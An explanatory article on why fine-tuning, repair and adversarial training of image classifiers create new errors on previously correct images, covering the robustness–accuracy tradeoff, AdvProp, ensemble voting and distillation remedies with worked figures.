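Fine-tuning on a misclassified image moves the boundary between two classes, and any correctly classified image that the boundary passes over becomes a new error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier separates 3s from 7s by a single measurement and predicts 7 when it is above 5. The 3s average 4 and the 7s average 6, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 of each digit, the classifier gets about 23 of the 3s and 23 of the 7s wrong. A generator then finds a 3 that measures 5.5, and training moves the boundary to 5.6 to classify it correctly. The classifier now gets only one of the original 3s wrong, but 212 of the 7s. The update has corrected 22 of the original 46 errors, a repair rate of 48%, but it has introduced 189 new ones, raising the total to 213.

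A deep network can bend its decision boundary near the failing image without shifting the whole boundary, so it may do much less damage to images it had classified correctly. The amount of damage depends on which of those images lie nearby. Ricci and colleagues describe the risk in terms of the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is small, a slight shift in the boundary turns a right answer into a wrong one. In extreme cases, confident answers become wrong too, for example when the network relies on a background feature that happens to correlate with a class.

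### How much accuracy does adversarial training cost?

Adversarial training alters every training image, so it shows the largest effect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 184 of 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Under the usual pixel limits, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons use a similar design rather than the same one, but the exact matches alone still show average losses of 4 to 14 points.

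These are net losses, so if accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 7.6 points, the negative flip rate is at least 7.6%, and higher if the new network also corrects some of the old one's errors.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and hard to attack. Each example has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features that each lean slightly towards the right class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.8% of the time.

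An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of the weak features to −0.03, so they now indicate the wrong class as reliably as they indicated the right one before. An attacked example whose strong feature is right then looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered data must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. It will also follow the weak features on the attacked examples that look the same, and there they are misleading. It therefore withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all examples. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

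The limit comes from the problem itself, so more data would not remove it. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST. It lowered clean accuracy with the full training sets, even when each batch also contained unaltered images.

Photographs probably don't resemble this constructed problem, because its two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks can usually change each pixel by at most 0.031, about a seventh of that. If classes are at least 2r apart, an attack that moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to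 any other. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest member would therefore still be right.

This proves that a suitable classifier exists for such data, but not that training on a limited number of images will find it. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) proved that such a classifier can exist even when there is too little training data to find it. In their construction, the label is an arbitrary function of several features that each equal 1 or −1. One further feature gives the label directly but is so small that an attacker can erase it. A classifier that uses the small feature is perfectly accurate on unaltered data, but to withstand attack it has to give the correct label for every combination of the large features. With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large features, which have 65,536 combinations. The training data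 therefore covers at most about 1.5% of the combinations, and the classifier must guess the labels of the rest. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger training sets reliably gave more resistant networks. Those networks were specially designed to limit how fast the output can change, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

A shortage of data can also explain why training on correctly labelled images reduces accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show this for a model that predicts a number from three inputs. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model takes the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer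 is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1), so the first weight is closer to its true value but the second is further from it. If the first input has variance 1 in ordinary data and the second has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough varied examples to determine all three weights would remove the problem.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. They then tested robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels extra images and a new network trains adversarially on both sets. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% for plain adversarial training to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training without the extra images reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so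 the extra data recovered more than half of the loss. However, ordinary training with the same extra images reached 96.4%, which leaves a gap of 4.6 points.

The type of alteration also matters. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy did not fall (95.0%, compared with 94.6%). The gains from more data may also be limited. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under attack grew with network and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

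### New errors after a repair

Repair methods usually change a network less than full adversarial training does, but they still create errors. You and colleagues report an average negative flip rate of 1.94% for methods that adjust the whole model, mostly through its training data, 1.72% for methods that edit neurons, and 0.94% for methods that edit layers. Layer edits broke fewer images partly because they corrected fewer errors. Whole-model methods broke about twice as many images but had about two and a half times the repair rate, so by this crude comparison they did no more damage per correction. The averages cover different datasets, because many methods failed on some of them. GenMuNN, which makes random changes to neurons, broke almost no images but corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

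Among the whole-model methods, fine-tuning caused fewer new errors on images the classifier had got right than retraining did. This happened at an average rate of 0.48% with DeepRepair, which fine-tunes, and 2.25% with Apricot, which retrains, though Apricot also corrected far more errors on MNIST.

Editable Training, which retrains with a different loss, is the most extreme case. It corrected 36.49% of the errors but newly misclassified 12.39% of the test images. These figures fit its results on CIFAR-10S, where the original classifier was 65.54% accurate. On 10,000 images, that is about 1,260 corrections and 1,240 new errors, so accuracy barely changed. The new classifier misclassified nearly one in five of the images the original had got right, although churn probably accounts for some of these errors.

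A classifier can keep its overall accuracy and still make many new errors. FSGMix did not lower accuracy on any dataset, yet on ImageNet it caused new errors on 3.51% of the test photographs, or about 880 of 25,000.

Fine-tuning can also cause damage that accuracy on unaltered images doesn't measure. HUDD, which retrains on selected failing images, gave one of the largest accuracy gains in the comparison, but it made the classifier easier to attack on every dataset. The relative increase in attack success rate was 7.4% on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10S. You et al. suggest that the network overfitted to a small number of failing images.

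New errors may also affect some groups of people more than others. On the UTKFace photographs, a layer-editing method called 3M-DNN increased the difference in true- and false-positive rates between racial groups by 44%, while a neuron-editing method called INNER reduced it by 34%.

### When adversarial images raise clean accuracy

In one well-known case, adversarial images made classifiers more accurate on ordinary photographs. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, argued that earlier attempts had failed because of batch normalization, the step that rescales signals inside a network by their mean and variance. Suppose a signal averages 2 on ordinary images and 4 on adversarial ones. In an evenly mixed batch, the layer subtracts 3 from every value, which suits neither kind. The layer also stores these averages for use after training, when they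 are wrong for ordinary images.

AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalization layers, a main set and an auxiliary set. For each batch of ordinary images, it generates adversarial copies by attacking the network through the auxiliary set. It then passes the ordinary images through the main set and the copies through the auxiliary set, adds the two losses and updates the weights that both passes share. After training, developers discard the auxiliary layers.

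On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%, which means it classified about 350 more of the 50,000 validation photographs correctly. A larger version, B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%. Four ResNets gained between 0.4 and 0.8 points with AdvProp, but lost between 1.4 and 3.2 points when trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images without separate normalization.

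Separate normalization explains only part of the gain, since B7 still reached 85.1% when trained on the mixture without it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a larger network and a weaker attack, which could change each pixel by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 16 in earlier work. The smallest network, B0, did best with a limit of 1. The separate layers mattered more on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. B7 got 37.7% of these right after ordinary training, 40.4% with the plain mixture and 44.7% with AdvProp. B0 improved only from 6.7% to 7.1%, so a small classifier is likely to gain much less.

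Later work supports the main result. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which aims to reduce the computation the method needs, re-implemented the original and found a gain of 0.8 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, twice what Xie and colleagues had reported. It also found gains of 4 to 6.5 points on corrupted and restyled images.

AdvProp differs from a repair in two ways. Xie and colleagues trained their networks from the start instead of fine-tuning a finished one, and they report results for ordinary, distorted and naturally hard photographs, not attacked ones. The higher accuracy is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many images went from right to wrong. Even repeating ordinary training on ImageNet changes several percent of the images from right to wrong, so AdvProp's networks probably misclassify many photographs that their ordinary counterparts get right.

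### Limiting the new errors

You et al. recommend FSGMix and HUDD with small learning rates for developers who want to preserve accuracy. Their evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from comparing gentler methods with more drastic ones, and the gentler ones generally corrected fewer errors.

The evidence for keeping original images in the training mixture is more direct. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 on adversarial images alone, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. Training on an equal mixture of original and adversarial images gave about 81.3%, recovering most of the loss. Mixing is not always enough, however, as the ResNet results show.

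A developer can also keep the old model and average its probabilities for each class with the new model's, which is called soft voting. Suppose the old model gives an ordinary 7 a probability of 0.8 of being a 7, and the new model gives it 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the answer stays right. But averaging can also undo a repair. The altered 3 whose probability of being a 3 rose from 0.02 to 0.9 after fine-tuning would average 0.46, and the system would classify it as a 7 again. Giving the new model more weight would keep this repair but protect fewer of the old answers.

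You and colleagues tested soft voting and four related methods on five repaired models. Hard voting takes the more confident model's answer when the two models disagree. The other three methods adjust for how uncertain each model is, for example by adding noise to the image and measuring how much the output changes. You and colleagues plot results only for the UTKFace classifier repaired by Apricot, and say that the other repaired models followed similar trends. All the methods lowered the negative flip rate, the attack success rate and the difference between racial groups, while accuracy stayed relatively high. These results don't show how many of Apricot's corrections survived. Running two models also roughly doubles the computation for each prediction, and You and colleagues caution that these methods reduce the problems without addressing their causes.

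Combining models can help with adversarially trained networks too. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared under the usual pixel limit, the one closest to the best ordinary classifier combines a robust network with an ordinary one, though it was still 4.3 points behind.

The last remedy penalizes negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version that starts by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. This is hard to enforce during training, so the method replaces the requirement with distillation, which penalizes differences between the new model's outputs and the old model's. Focal distillation, from the work on positive-congruent training by Yan, Xiong and their colleagues, concentrates the penalty on images the old model got right, leaving the new model freer to change its answers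 on the images the old model got wrong.

Ricci and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 trained first on some of the classes and then on more. ELODI trains one network to imitate the combined output of several. Their method, margin-preserving training, imitates both the old model and a separately trained new one, and adds a constant to the scores of the new classes during training so that the old classes keep wide margins. The table gives results for two versions each of focal distillation and margin-preserving training, one comparing probabilities and the other raw scores.

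| Method | Negative flip rate | Error rate, original classes | Error rate, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% |
| Focal distillation, probabilities | 8.09% | 27.73% | 32.69% |
| Focal distillation, raw scores | 7.55% | 27.98% | 34.70% |
| ELODI | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% |
| Margin-preserving, probabilities | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% |
| Margin-preserving, raw scores | 6.02% | 25.46% | 34.12% |

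The best method removed about a third of the negative flips, and the version that compares probabilities did so without raising the overall error rate. The version that compares raw scores kept the new model closer to the old one but lowered overall accuracy by more than a point.

Distillation would work in the same way for a repair, though the constant for new classes would have no effect because a repair adds no classes. Distillation on the training images has a weakness here, because a trained classifier already gets most of them right, often by wide margins, so they give little information about which new images are close to changing class. Unlabelled images from the classifier's actual use could fill that gap, because the old model can supply the outputs to imitate. Robust self-training, which recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, uses the original model's predictions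 in much the same way.
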